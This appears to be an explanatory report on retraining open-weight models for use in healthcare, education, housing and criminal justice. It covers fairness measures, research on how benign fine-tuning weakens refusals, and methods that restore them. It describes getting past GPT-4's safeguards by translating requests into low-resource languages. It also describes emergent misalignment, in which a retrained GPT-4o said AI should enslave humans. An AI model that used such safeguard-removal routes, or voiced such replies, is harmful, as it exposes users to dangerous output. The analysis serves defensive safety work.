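# Retraining open foundation models for safety and equity in healthcare, education, criminal justice, housing and online platforms

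## What is retraining an open model, and why might it help safety and equity?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and change because its developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters set during training. Retraining, or fine-tuning, means training the model further on new data, which changes its weights and therefore its answers. A hospital might retrain a general language model on its discharge notes, a school might use marked essays, and a housing charity might use its case files. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the models, sometimes including limited fine-tuning.

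On 26 February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, published a request for comment titled *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). In question 2(b), it asked whether open models could reduce equity in AI systems that affect people's rights and safety, such as those used in healthcare, education, criminal justice, housing and online platforms. In question 3(c), it asked whether open weights, "and in particular the ability to retrain models", could advance equity in those same areas.

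After receiving 332 comments, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and it advised the government to keep monitoring. The chapter *Societal Risks and Well-Being* spends a few paragraphs on discrimination. It credits open weights mainly with letting a wider community of researchers test models for bias. It also warns that others can retrain a model to remove its developer's guardrails against biased output, then use it in decisions about healthcare or sentencing with little oversight. NTIA left the question of whether open models add substantially to the risk of discrimination to further research. Its answer to Question 3(c) was therefore more about inspecting models than retraining them.

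President Biden's Executive Order 14110 had required this exercise. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025).

### How retraining works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it uses billions of numbers called weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Developers set the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the real next token more probable. Retraining continues this process with a much smaller, more targeted set of examples.

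Its plainest form is supervised fine-tuning. The deployer (the organisation that puts the model to use) collects pairs, each with an input $x$ and the output $y$ that it wants, such as a discharge note and a summary that a patient can follow. For each pair the program computes how probable the model finds each token of the wanted output, given the input and the tokens before it. It then adjusts the weights to raise those probabilities. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the goal as

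$$\max_{\Phi}\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_{\Phi}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $\Phi$ stands for all the weights and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the output. Nothing in this formula checks whether $y$ was a good answer or a fair one. If the case files show caseworkers sending one group to worse housing, the model gets closer to the goal by doing the same.

Adjusting every weight is expensive. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues needed 1.2 terabytes of graphics memory to do it. Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, brought that down to 350 gigabytes. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small update to add to them. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and for one such matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns the retrained version is

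$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and the rank $r$ is a small number that the deployer picks. (In practice a constant also scales $BA$.) The product $BA$ is as large as $W$, but training touches only the entries of $B$ and $A$. Take a matrix of 4096 by 4096, which holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 16, $B$ and $A$ hold 65,536 numbers each, so the update has 131,072 numbers to learn, or 0.8% of the original. Before training starts, $A$ contains random numbers and $B$ only zeros. Their product is therefore zero, and the model begins exactly where the developer left it.

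A deployer can add $BA$ to $W$, then subtract it to recover the original model if they dislike the result. They can also keep $BA$ separate and swap it for another update, which reduces the storage needed for multiple versions. Hu and colleagues calculated that a hundred retrained versions of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one shared model plus a hundred LoRA updates.

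LoRA performs about as well as full retraining on the sort of dataset a hospital or school is likely to have. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models. They did equally well on small and medium-sized datasets, but LoRA fell behind once the data exceeded what its small matrices could hold. LoRA worked best when applied to all of a model's layers, whereas Hu and colleagues had applied it only to the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that even when the two methods score equally, they leave weight matrices with very different internal structure. Two models that score equally on the task they were retrained for may therefore still differ in other ways, including safety and bias.

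Supervised fine-tuning needs someone to write the right answer. Often it is easier to say which of two answers is better, and preference training uses judgements of that kind. The common method is Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). It usually starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. That model writes two answers to each prompt, and a person marks one as better. A frozen copy of the starting model, the reference, stays on hand for comparison. Training then minimises, on average over all pairs,

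$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w)-s(y_l)\,]\big),\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

$y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ the worse one. $P_{\text{new}}(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer $y$, and $P_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the probability under the reference, so $s(y)$ measures how far training has moved the model towards that answer. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when training moves the model further towards the better answer than towards the worse one. At the start, both ratios are 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the better answer while halving that of the worse, the loss drops to about 0.63. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift achieves the same drop, so $\beta$ controls how far the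 model moves from the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order change the weights most.

The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to give answers that score highly. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO was at least as good at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion weights. None of those tests measured fairness. The effect on equity depends on who marks the pairs of answers and what they look for. A clinic could mark down every answer that takes a patient's pain less seriously because of race, but carelessly marked pairs would just as efficiently train the model to give such answers.

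### Measuring safety and equity

Safety here means that the model avoids harmful answers, such as instructions for a crime, and dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose. Equity concerns differences between groups in how the model treats people or how often it makes errors about them. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. A benefits chatbot that refuses every request for help with a crime may still misjudge disabled applicants twice as often as others, and a model that gives wrong doses to every group at the same rate is unsafe even though its error rates are equal.

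The usual measure of the first kind of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. A model could score zero by refusing everything, so careful testers also count over-refusals, which are legitimate requests that it refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Neither number measures how often a model gives wrong doses. That requires ordinary accuracy tests, with someone who knows the subject judging how bad each error would be.

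Safety failures can affect some groups more than others. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties in the digital age, gave NTIA an example from 2023 (CDT, 2024). Researchers translated harmful English requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Hmong, and got past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 79% of the time by combining these languages. CDT pointed out that attackers can exploit this weakness, and that the safeguards will also work less well for ordinary people who speak those languages.

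The most direct check for unequal treatment is a counterfactual test, which changes only a person's group in a case to see whether the model's answer changes. CDT's comments describe a similar study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which used dialect as the marker of group. GPT-4 was more likely to suggest a death sentence for a defendant whose statement was in African American English than for one who used Standard American English. Models that showed no overt racial bias still showed this covert bias, and larger models showed more of it. Training on human feedback could reduce covert bias, but it could also make things worse by teaching a model to hide overt bias while keeping the covert kind. Developers who use preference training to fix bias could therefore miss covert bias if they check only for offensive language.

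A counterfactual test looks at one case at a time. To see how a model treats whole groups, researchers compare rates, and two measures recur. Statistical parity holds when the model predicts each outcome equally often for every group. Equality of opportunity holds when people who truly belong in an outcome are correctly placed there equally often in every group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1, A=a)\ \text{ is the same for every group } a$$

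with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the true outcome and $A$ the group. The second measure comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, who also define a stricter version, equalized odds, that requires equal rates of false alarms as well.

Suppose a city screens 100 people in each of two groups for supportive housing. Fifty people in group A and 20 in group B need it. Three models might select people as follows.

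| Model | Chosen from A | Chosen from B | Found, of those in need in A | Found, of those in need in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 50 | 20 | 50 of 50 (100%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Chooses equal numbers | 35 | 35 | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Chooses equal numbers, with more errors | 35 | 35 | 30 of 50 (60%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

The errorless model meets equality of opportunity but fails statistical parity by 30 points. The other two models meet statistical parity exactly, but one overlooks 15 people in group A who need housing, and the other finds only three in ten of the people in group B who need it. Anyone who reports only statistical parity would rate those two models the same.

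Even after choosing the right fairness measure, a team must decide what value to aim for. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes a study of models that predict homelessness in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Black residents are 14% of the population and were about 60% of those who became homeless. The researchers divided the share of at-risk Black residents whom the models identified by the corresponding share for at-risk white residents. They wanted a ratio above 1, to offset the heavier burden on Black residents, and counted average ratios of 1.34 and 1.14 as meeting their standard. A team aiming for strict equality of opportunity, which requires a ratio of 1, could judge the same results a failure.

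Equality of opportunity also assumes that the true outcome is known. Often there is only a record of it, which may be wrong more often for one group than for another, a problem known as label bias. A model can match such records equally well for every group and still be unfair.

### The argument over open weights

Much of the case for open weights is that data can stay with the institution that holds it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can customise them more deeply, and users can adapt and run them on their own machines. The developer cannot take them back and cannot see by default what anyone does with them. A hospital that retrains on its own hardware never has to send patient records to an outside company, and the same is true of a school with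 pupils' files or a court with sealed ones. These records describe the people a general model's training data is likely to cover least.

Customising also lets people serve groups that the big developers neglect. CDT pointed to researchers who had used Meta's Llama 2 to build models for Southeast Asian languages, and to retrained chatbots from 2023 that cost between $100 and $600 to train. At that price, money is not much of an obstacle for a school district, but skill may be. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, estimate that fine-tuning requires about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides, and fewer districts have staff with that knowledge.

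Kapoor and colleagues also argue that open models shift power away from developers. The developer of a closed model alone decides what it may say, for every user everywhere, while an open model lets people closer to the use set those limits. This is useful where a general rule works badly, as when a filter against sexual content stops a clinic from answering questions about contraception. But the same freedom lets a landlord weaken a model's ethical safeguards.

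The civil rights organisations that answered NTIA proposed independent auditing, which open weights make easier, as the remedy for harmful automated decisions. In the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024), the American Civil Liberties Union, the National Fair Housing Alliance and two other groups described harms that such decisions already cause. Tenant-screening programs attribute one person's eviction record to another with a similar name. Exam-proctoring tools fail to recognise students of color and flag disabled students' eye movements as cheating. A widely used hospital algorithm referred Black patients for extra care less often than equally ill white patients. The coalition mentions retraining mainly in its definition of openness, which includes the ability to build on a model by "tuning" it, and as something vendors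 should answer for. Many of its examples also involve older and simpler systems than language models, so they show a real need but not that retraining an open language model would meet it.

The auditing argument is a good one, and CDT could cite a concrete obstacle to auditing closed models. Hofmann and colleagues could not run all their dialect tests on GPT-4, because OpenAI's interface revealed only the five most probable next tokens and some of the tests needed the probabilities of many more. An auditor with the weights can compute any of these probabilities and trace which part of an input drove an answer. But Kapoor and colleagues note that finding out how a bias arose also requires the training data, which developers of open models commonly withhold. The coalition's own example supports this. The federal Bureau of Prisons uses a tool called PATTERN to predict whether a prisoner will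 reoffend. Its makers built it on records of rearrest or return to custody, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest, and an auditor with only the model's weights could easily miss that.

Seger and colleagues make the opposing case. They worry mainly about misuse of far more capable models, for weapons or cyberattacks, but one of their concerns also applies directly to hospitals and housing offices. Flaws in a base model, including bias, pass into every product that others build on it. If the developer publishes a corrected version, nobody can make deployers adopt it. Users of ordinary open-source software already neglect updates, even though those updates usually benefit them. A safety fix to a model often removes a capability, which gives users a reason to skip it. They have even less incentive to install a fix for bias, because a skewed screening model harms the applicant,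 not the landlord who runs it. Retraining also makes it harder to switch to the corrected model, because a LoRA update is specific to the weights it was trained on and generally has to be retrained and tested again. Seger and colleagues also warn that safeguards may stop working once someone fine-tunes the model.

CDT replied to that last warning that safeguards in closed models have also proved fragile under fine-tuning, so fragility alone does not distinguish open models from closed ones. It conceded that released weights cannot be recalled. Once weights are on thousands of machines, no one can block a user or patch a filter for everyone, as a closed provider can in an afternoon.

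The two sides largely describe the same facts. Because a hospital runs the model on its own premises, no outside company sees its patients' records or will notice when the model starts to fail some of those patients. The privacy that makes retraining attractive in these sectors therefore leaves deployers solely responsible for finding errors. How much open weights improve equity then depends on whether deployers look for errors, and in particular whether they check results for each group separately.

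Overall accuracy is not enough to judge whether retraining has made a model fairer. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026), a study conducted with a homelessness nonprofit, tested how well Llama models predicted housing placements from caseworkers' notes, with and without fine-tuning. It found that fine-tuning on data in which some groups were scarce could widen the gaps between groups even as overall accuracy rose.

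## Does retraining on ordinary data weaken a model's safety training?

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually give it safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and avoid harmful output. Seger and colleagues warned that fine-tuning might undo this training. It often does, even when the new data contains nothing harmful, but the loss ranges from almost none of the model's refusals to most of them.

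Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, retrained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on public datasets that people use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. After one pass through a dataset, the researchers sent the model harmful requests and had GPT-4 judge its replies. The table gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer.

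| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ for the same model because each dataset has its own standing instructions. Deliberately harmful training data did far more damage, raising both models' rates to 80% or higher. Harmless data also weakened some refusals more than others. In every case, the models complied more readily with requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than with the rest.

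The researchers retrained GPT-3.5, a closed model, through OpenAI's own service, so the results support CDT's reply to Seger and colleagues. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarizes this work for policymakers and advises them to focus more on how people use models than on whether the weights are open.

Refusals are only one part of safety training. In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) used LoRA to retrain six small chat models from Google, Meta and Microsoft on Dolly. They then gave each model 2,400 prompts and scored the output with a hate-speech classifier. The share of output classified as toxic rose in five of the six models. It rose from 1.1% to 8.8% for Gemma-2B, from 0.6% to 6.0% for Gemma-2-2B, and by about three percentage points each for Llama-3.1-8B and two Phi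 models. For Llama-2-7B it fell from 6.3% to 5.8%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

The prompts included 100 each on race, gender, age and religion. On the race prompts, toxic output rose from 1% to 9% in Phi-3 and from 1% to 10% in Gemma-2-2B. That is only eight or nine more answers per model, but the classifier flags only abuse aimed at a group, so these failures are directly relevant to equity.

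Hawkins and colleagues also tested popular models that other people had retrained and published. A German version of Llama-3.1-8B was about as toxic as the original, a Chinese version perhaps slightly more so, and a customer-support version of Gemma-2B more than twice as toxic as the original, at 2.4%. None of the publishers had reported any safety tests, so a school or charity that downloaded one of these models could not have known whether retraining had made it more toxic.

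### How large and how consistent is the loss?

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, made 138 retrained versions of eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They counted 84 of these versions as weakened, meaning that the attack success rate rose by at least 10 percentage points.

The form of the data made a large difference. When the researchers applied LoRA to seven of the models, with three runs per dataset, training on Alpaca weakened the safety training of all 21 versions, while Dolly weakened it in 18 and programming instructions in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly changed the rate by only a few points. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, which got 23 to 35 points worse after training on the mathematics problems. A hospital that trains a model to answer exam-style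 questions probably risks less than one that uses open-ended instructions, but it cannot assume that its model will behave like most of the others.

Retraining could weaken larger models too. Among the weakened LoRA versions of Qwen3, those with 8 billion weights answered 23% to 34% of harmful requests, and those with 32 billion answered 13% to 22%. Results also varied between runs that differed only in their random seed (the number that sets the order of the data and other random choices), typically by 5 points and in one case by 26. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) also reported unstable safety scores in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*.

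The retraining method can matter more than any of this. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, either adjusting every weight or using LoRA. They measured the attack success rate and the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four choices per question.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
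|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, full retraining | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Attack success rate, LoRA | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| MMLU score, full retraining | 68.6% | 55.0% | 28.0% |
| MMLU score, LoRA | 68.6% | 68.2% | 65.3% |

The LoRA model is more worrying in practice than the fully retrained one, although the figures for full retraining look worse. The LoRA model kept nearly all its general knowledge while answering 45% of harmful requests, so a deployer who checked only accuracy would see nothing wrong. Anyone who tested the fully retrained model would notice the damage, and few deployers would use it, because its exam score after 5,000 examples was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B held up better under LoRA, answering 9.1% of harmful requests after 5,000 examples.

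Other experiments found very little loss of safety. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained two models to summarise conversations. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% for Gemma-1.1-7B. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, retrained three newer Llama and Qwen models on a cleaned-up version of Alpaca. On a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help), the models then averaged between 1.0 and 1.7 across three sets of harmful requests.

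One of those three was Llama-3.1-8B, which became much less safe after Alpaca training in the experiments by Cao and colleagues. The two teams used different versions of the dataset, different training settings and different scoring, and neither study shows which of these explains the different results. The names of the model and dataset are therefore not enough to predict the result.

A safety test in English is not enough on its own. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 harmless questions and answers into eight other languages and retrained six small models on each version, including the English one. After retraining in English, Gemma-3-1B answered 65.5% of harmful English requests, up from 30.2%. Qwen3-0.6B's rate fell from 83.2% to 69.8%, but it also answered fewer harmless requests, which suggests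 that the model was breaking down rather than becoming safer. Models with 3 to 4 billion weights generally changed less.

Testing a retrained model only in English can miss safety losses in other languages. Training Gemma-3-4B in English hardly affected it, and training it in other languages generally made it refuse more harmful requests in English. But after training in Portuguese, it answered four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. A clinic that retrains a model for its Portuguese-speaking patients but tests its safety only in English could conclude that the model has become safer, when it has become much less safe for those patients.

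Repeated retraining weakens safety further. *SafeAnchor* (2026) used LoRA to adapt Llama-2-7B-Chat to three fields in turn. The model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 78.3, then 61.5, then 43.6, with a slightly bigger drop each time. A deployer who updates a model regularly should compare each new version with the developer's original model, since a comparison with the previous version would show only the latest drop.

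### Why do refusals weaken?

One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer. When Qi, Panda and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base Llama-2 model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time. When they started its answers with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. Ordinary text that begins with a refusal seldom goes on to give the help, so a model that has learned to continue ordinary text needs little more than a refusal phrase at the start of its answer to keep refusing.

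To see where safety training had changed the model, they compared the safety-trained and raw versions one token at a time along harmful answers, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}P_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{P_{\text{safe}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_{\text{raw}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ ranges over every possible next token. $D_t$ is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose there were only two possible openings, a refusal and an answer, and the safe model gave the refusal a probability of 0.96 while the raw model gave it 0.20. $D_t$ would then be about 1.4. In the real models, $D_t$ was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives this pattern mathematically. Because a model tends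 to continue an answer the way it began, training provides little signal to change the later tokens.

If refusals depend on the first few tokens of a response, retraining can weaken them by changing only those tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by limiting how much retraining could change the model's predictions for the first five tokens. After Llama-2 was retrained on conversation summaries, its attack success rate was 3.2% with this limit and 23.4% without it, and its summaries were nearly as good.

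A second explanation is forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier, including the difference between harmful and harmless requests. The toxicity results fit this only partly. After Dolly training, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B were roughly as toxic as their raw versions, as expected if their safety training had worn off. But Gemma-2B reached 8.8%, compared with 5.0% for its raw version, and forgetting alone cannot make a model more toxic than its raw version.

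Cao and colleagues tested forgetting more directly. For each original model they built a probe, a simple formula that reads the model's internal numbers at one point in the text and scores how harmful the request is. They then applied the same probe, unchanged, to every retrained version and measured how well it still separated the two kinds of request:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}}}{s}$$

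where each $\mu$ is an average score and $s$ is the spread of scores within the two groups. At the last token of the request, $d'$ stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in all 138 versions, including one that answered 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token before the answer begins, it fell to a median of 38% in the weakened versions, against 87% in the others. The retrained models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it had less influence at the point where the answer starts. (A probe shows what information is present and cannot prove that the model uses it.)

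Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by copying the internal numbers from the last layer of a safe model into its retrained version, just as the answer began. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words, but it is limited evidence because the last layer almost entirely determines the next word anyway. Better evidence is that just starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut one retrained model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without changing any weights, although another's fell only from 85.7% to 34.9%. Forgetting may still matter in longer training runs, where general knowledge also declined.

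A third explanation is that training on harmless data makes a model more likely to start its answers by helping. Alpaca and Dolly consist of thousands of requests, nearly all followed by a helpful answer, which would explain why they do more harm than mathematics problems. Some researchers have blamed a minority of examples that happen to push the weights in the same direction as harmful data would. Removing those examples would help, but most of the loss would remain. When Guo and colleagues trained on the 100 Alpaca examples that pushed the weights least in that direction, according to one ranking method, the attack success rate still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples.

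Wang and colleagues argue more specifically that the risk comes from harmless requests that the original model tends to refuse. Training the model to answer these requests teaches it to replace refusals with answers, and it may then do the same with harmful requests. In their experiments, this happened only when the model initially refused many of the training requests and those requests did not share an obvious surface feature. When they did share one, the model could learn a narrow exception for requests with that feature and keep refusing the rest.

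The second condition made a large difference. In two datasets with the same harmless answers, the original model refused 91% and 94% of the requests. The model failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on the first dataset, which had no such feature, but only 5% after training on the second, which had one. In a separate comparison of four datasets, again with identical answers, harmfulness rose steadily with the share of requests that the original model had refused.

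This matters for the sectors that NTIA asked about, because their ordinary work often involves requests that a cautious model refuses. A clinic needs answers about overdoses, a court about violent crimes, and a housing charity about domestic abuse. Correcting these over-refusals is a good reason to retrain a model, but according to Wang and colleagues it is also the kind of training most likely to weaken refusals in general. They did not train on clinical or court records, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Screening the data for harmful content would probably not catch the problem, since a standard content filter flagged none of the examples in the harmless dataset that weakened safety the most.

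### What happens when the training data contains personal details?

Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, retrained open chat models with up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking company's customer support. One set of training data included customers' personal details, a second left them out, and a third included them but swapped the roles in the conversation.

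Before retraining, the models gave a strong refusal to only 42.6% of harmful requests on average, and afterwards to fewer than 10%. Refusals fell most when the training data included personal details, and the models trained on those details also leaked them. More than a tenth of their responses were harmful answers that contained personal information. Some models gave out identifying details in reply to philosophical questions unrelated to bookings. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks but did not reliably restore refusals.

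Retraining on a hospital's own hardware does not prevent such leaks, because the model may still repeat one patient's details to another. Removing names and addresses before training protects privacy and, on this evidence, also preserves some of the model's refusals. Removal alone is not enough, because the models trained without personal details still lost many of their refusals.

How much personal information a model leaks after retraining depends on the data and the model. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that retraining generally caused larger leaks in larger models. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), retraining increased leaks from an artificial dataset but reduced the total from a small set of pathology records. The model leaked more names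 and fewer postcodes from those records, so the total can fall even when leaks of the most directly identifying details rise.

### What happens when the training data is wrong?

The training answers described so far were harmless. Training a model on bad answers in one narrow area can sometimes make it misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer did not mention. The original model gave no harmful or hostile replies to a set of questions unrelated to code. The retrained model gave such replies to about a fifth of the questions, including replies that AI should enslave humans.

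Training on the same insecure code did not cause the broad misbehaviour when the requests explained that the code was for a computer security class. This suggests that, without that explanation, the model learned something more general than how to write insecure code, closer to the character of someone who would secretly give it to a user.

Training on wrong medical advice has the same effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained models on harmful medical, financial or sports advice and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights.

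Later training on harmless data may not fully repair the damage. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which a model, after narrow retraining, described a picture in a way that had nothing to do with it. A judge scored that answer at 95 for misalignment. After further training on harmless data, the score fell to 55, but the new answer was judgmental and relied on stereotypes.

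Hospital and housing records differ from these datasets, in which nearly every answer was bad. A few mistyped doses among thousands of sound notes would probably teach a model some wrong doses without changing its general behaviour. Systematic errors are more concerning, such as when a clinic's notes routinely dismiss pain in one group of patients. It is uncertain whether learning that pattern would also cause wider misbehaviour, because the experiments used plainly harmful advice, not the subtler bias of real records. A deployer with doubts about its records should therefore test the retrained model on questions outside its field as well as on the task it was trained for.

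## Which retraining methods preserve or restore safety?

A deployer can preserve or restore a model's refusals by changing the training data, by limiting how far retraining moves the weights, or by repairing the model afterwards. Several of these methods undid most of the damage in their inventors' experiments. A later comparison on small models found no benefit from three of them, and one made the models less safe.

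### Adding safety examples to the data

The simplest precaution is to mix harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into the training data. This requires only a set of suitable examples and slightly longer training. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared this precaution with its own method on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no refusal phrase, and by that measure the original model had an attack success rate of 3.0%.

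| Training data | Ordinary LoRA | With ten safety examples | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 conversation summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
| About 50,000 Alpaca examples | 86.7% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

Ten safety examples cancelled out 100 harmful ones but did little when mixed with 50,000 examples from Alpaca. The Alpaca test was hardly fair, because ten examples made up only 0.02% of the data, and earlier research had found that 3%, or about 1,500 examples for Alpaca, could be enough. Still, the result shows that a deployer should set the number of safety examples as a share of the data, so that the number rises as the dataset grows.

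### Keeping the update in safe directions

Safe LoRA needs no extra data and no extra training. It uses two sets of weights that most developers of open models publish: those of the chat model and those of the raw model it came from. For each weight matrix, it takes the difference

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{raw}}$$

which shows how the developer's own training moved the weights. Hsu and colleagues assume that an update pointing in very different directions from $V$ is likely to damage safety. They therefore take the finished LoRA update $\Delta W = BA$ and compute a restricted version:

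$$\Delta W_{\text{safe}} = C\,\Delta W,\qquad C=\frac{VV^{\top}}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $V^{\top}$ is $V$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Multiplying the update by $C$ emphasizes the parts that lie along directions in which the developer's training moved the weights furthest. The method then uses the restricted update only in layers where the similarity between the original and restricted updates falls below a threshold, because restricting every layer would discard more of what the model had just learned.

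For Llama-2 trained on harmless conversation summaries, restricting about 11% of the layers cut the attack success rate from 9.7% to 3.9% without making the summaries worse. Llama-3-8B gained much less because ordinary retraining had barely weakened its safety. Restricting about 35% of its layers cut the rate only from 7.3% to 7.0% and lowered the summary score from 49.0% to 47.6%.

Deployers using Safe LoRA still have to find a good threshold. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which introduces a rival method that merges selected layers with those of a safer model, tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 when testing Safe LoRA on Llama and Qwen models. Newer methods are designed to keep more of the useful training. *CSULoRA* (2026) gradually weakens the parts of the update that fit poorly with safety training instead of removing them, and *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) applies its restrictions during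 training.

### Training the model again for safety

A deployer can also retrain for the task first and then use preference training, with pairs that mark the safer answer as better. This takes a second training run and usually thousands of pairs, and it can fail without visible signs in the model's answers. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) applied direct preference optimization (DPO) to retrained models, with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. In the models that had safety training before they were retrained, DPO changed the attack success rate by only 0.1 percentage points on average.

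The training logs show why. The DPO loss stayed at its starting value of about 0.69 throughout, and the models scored the better answer higher in only 51.5% of pairs, barely above chance. Paramkusham had used a low learning rate and a single pass through the data, and had drawn the pairs from the whole dataset instead of the part about harmful requests. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against preference training in general. Deployers can still use the loss as a quick check, because a model whose loss never leaves 0.69 has learned nothing from the pairs.

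Many organisations have no such pairs but do have a written policy. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyAlign*, train directly from one. A strong language model reads the policy and writes requests that would violate it. The method then uses two copies of the model that the deployer wants to train. One, the teacher, has the policy in its prompt, and the other, the student, does not. The student answers each request, and training brings its predictions closer to the teacher's at every token by minimising

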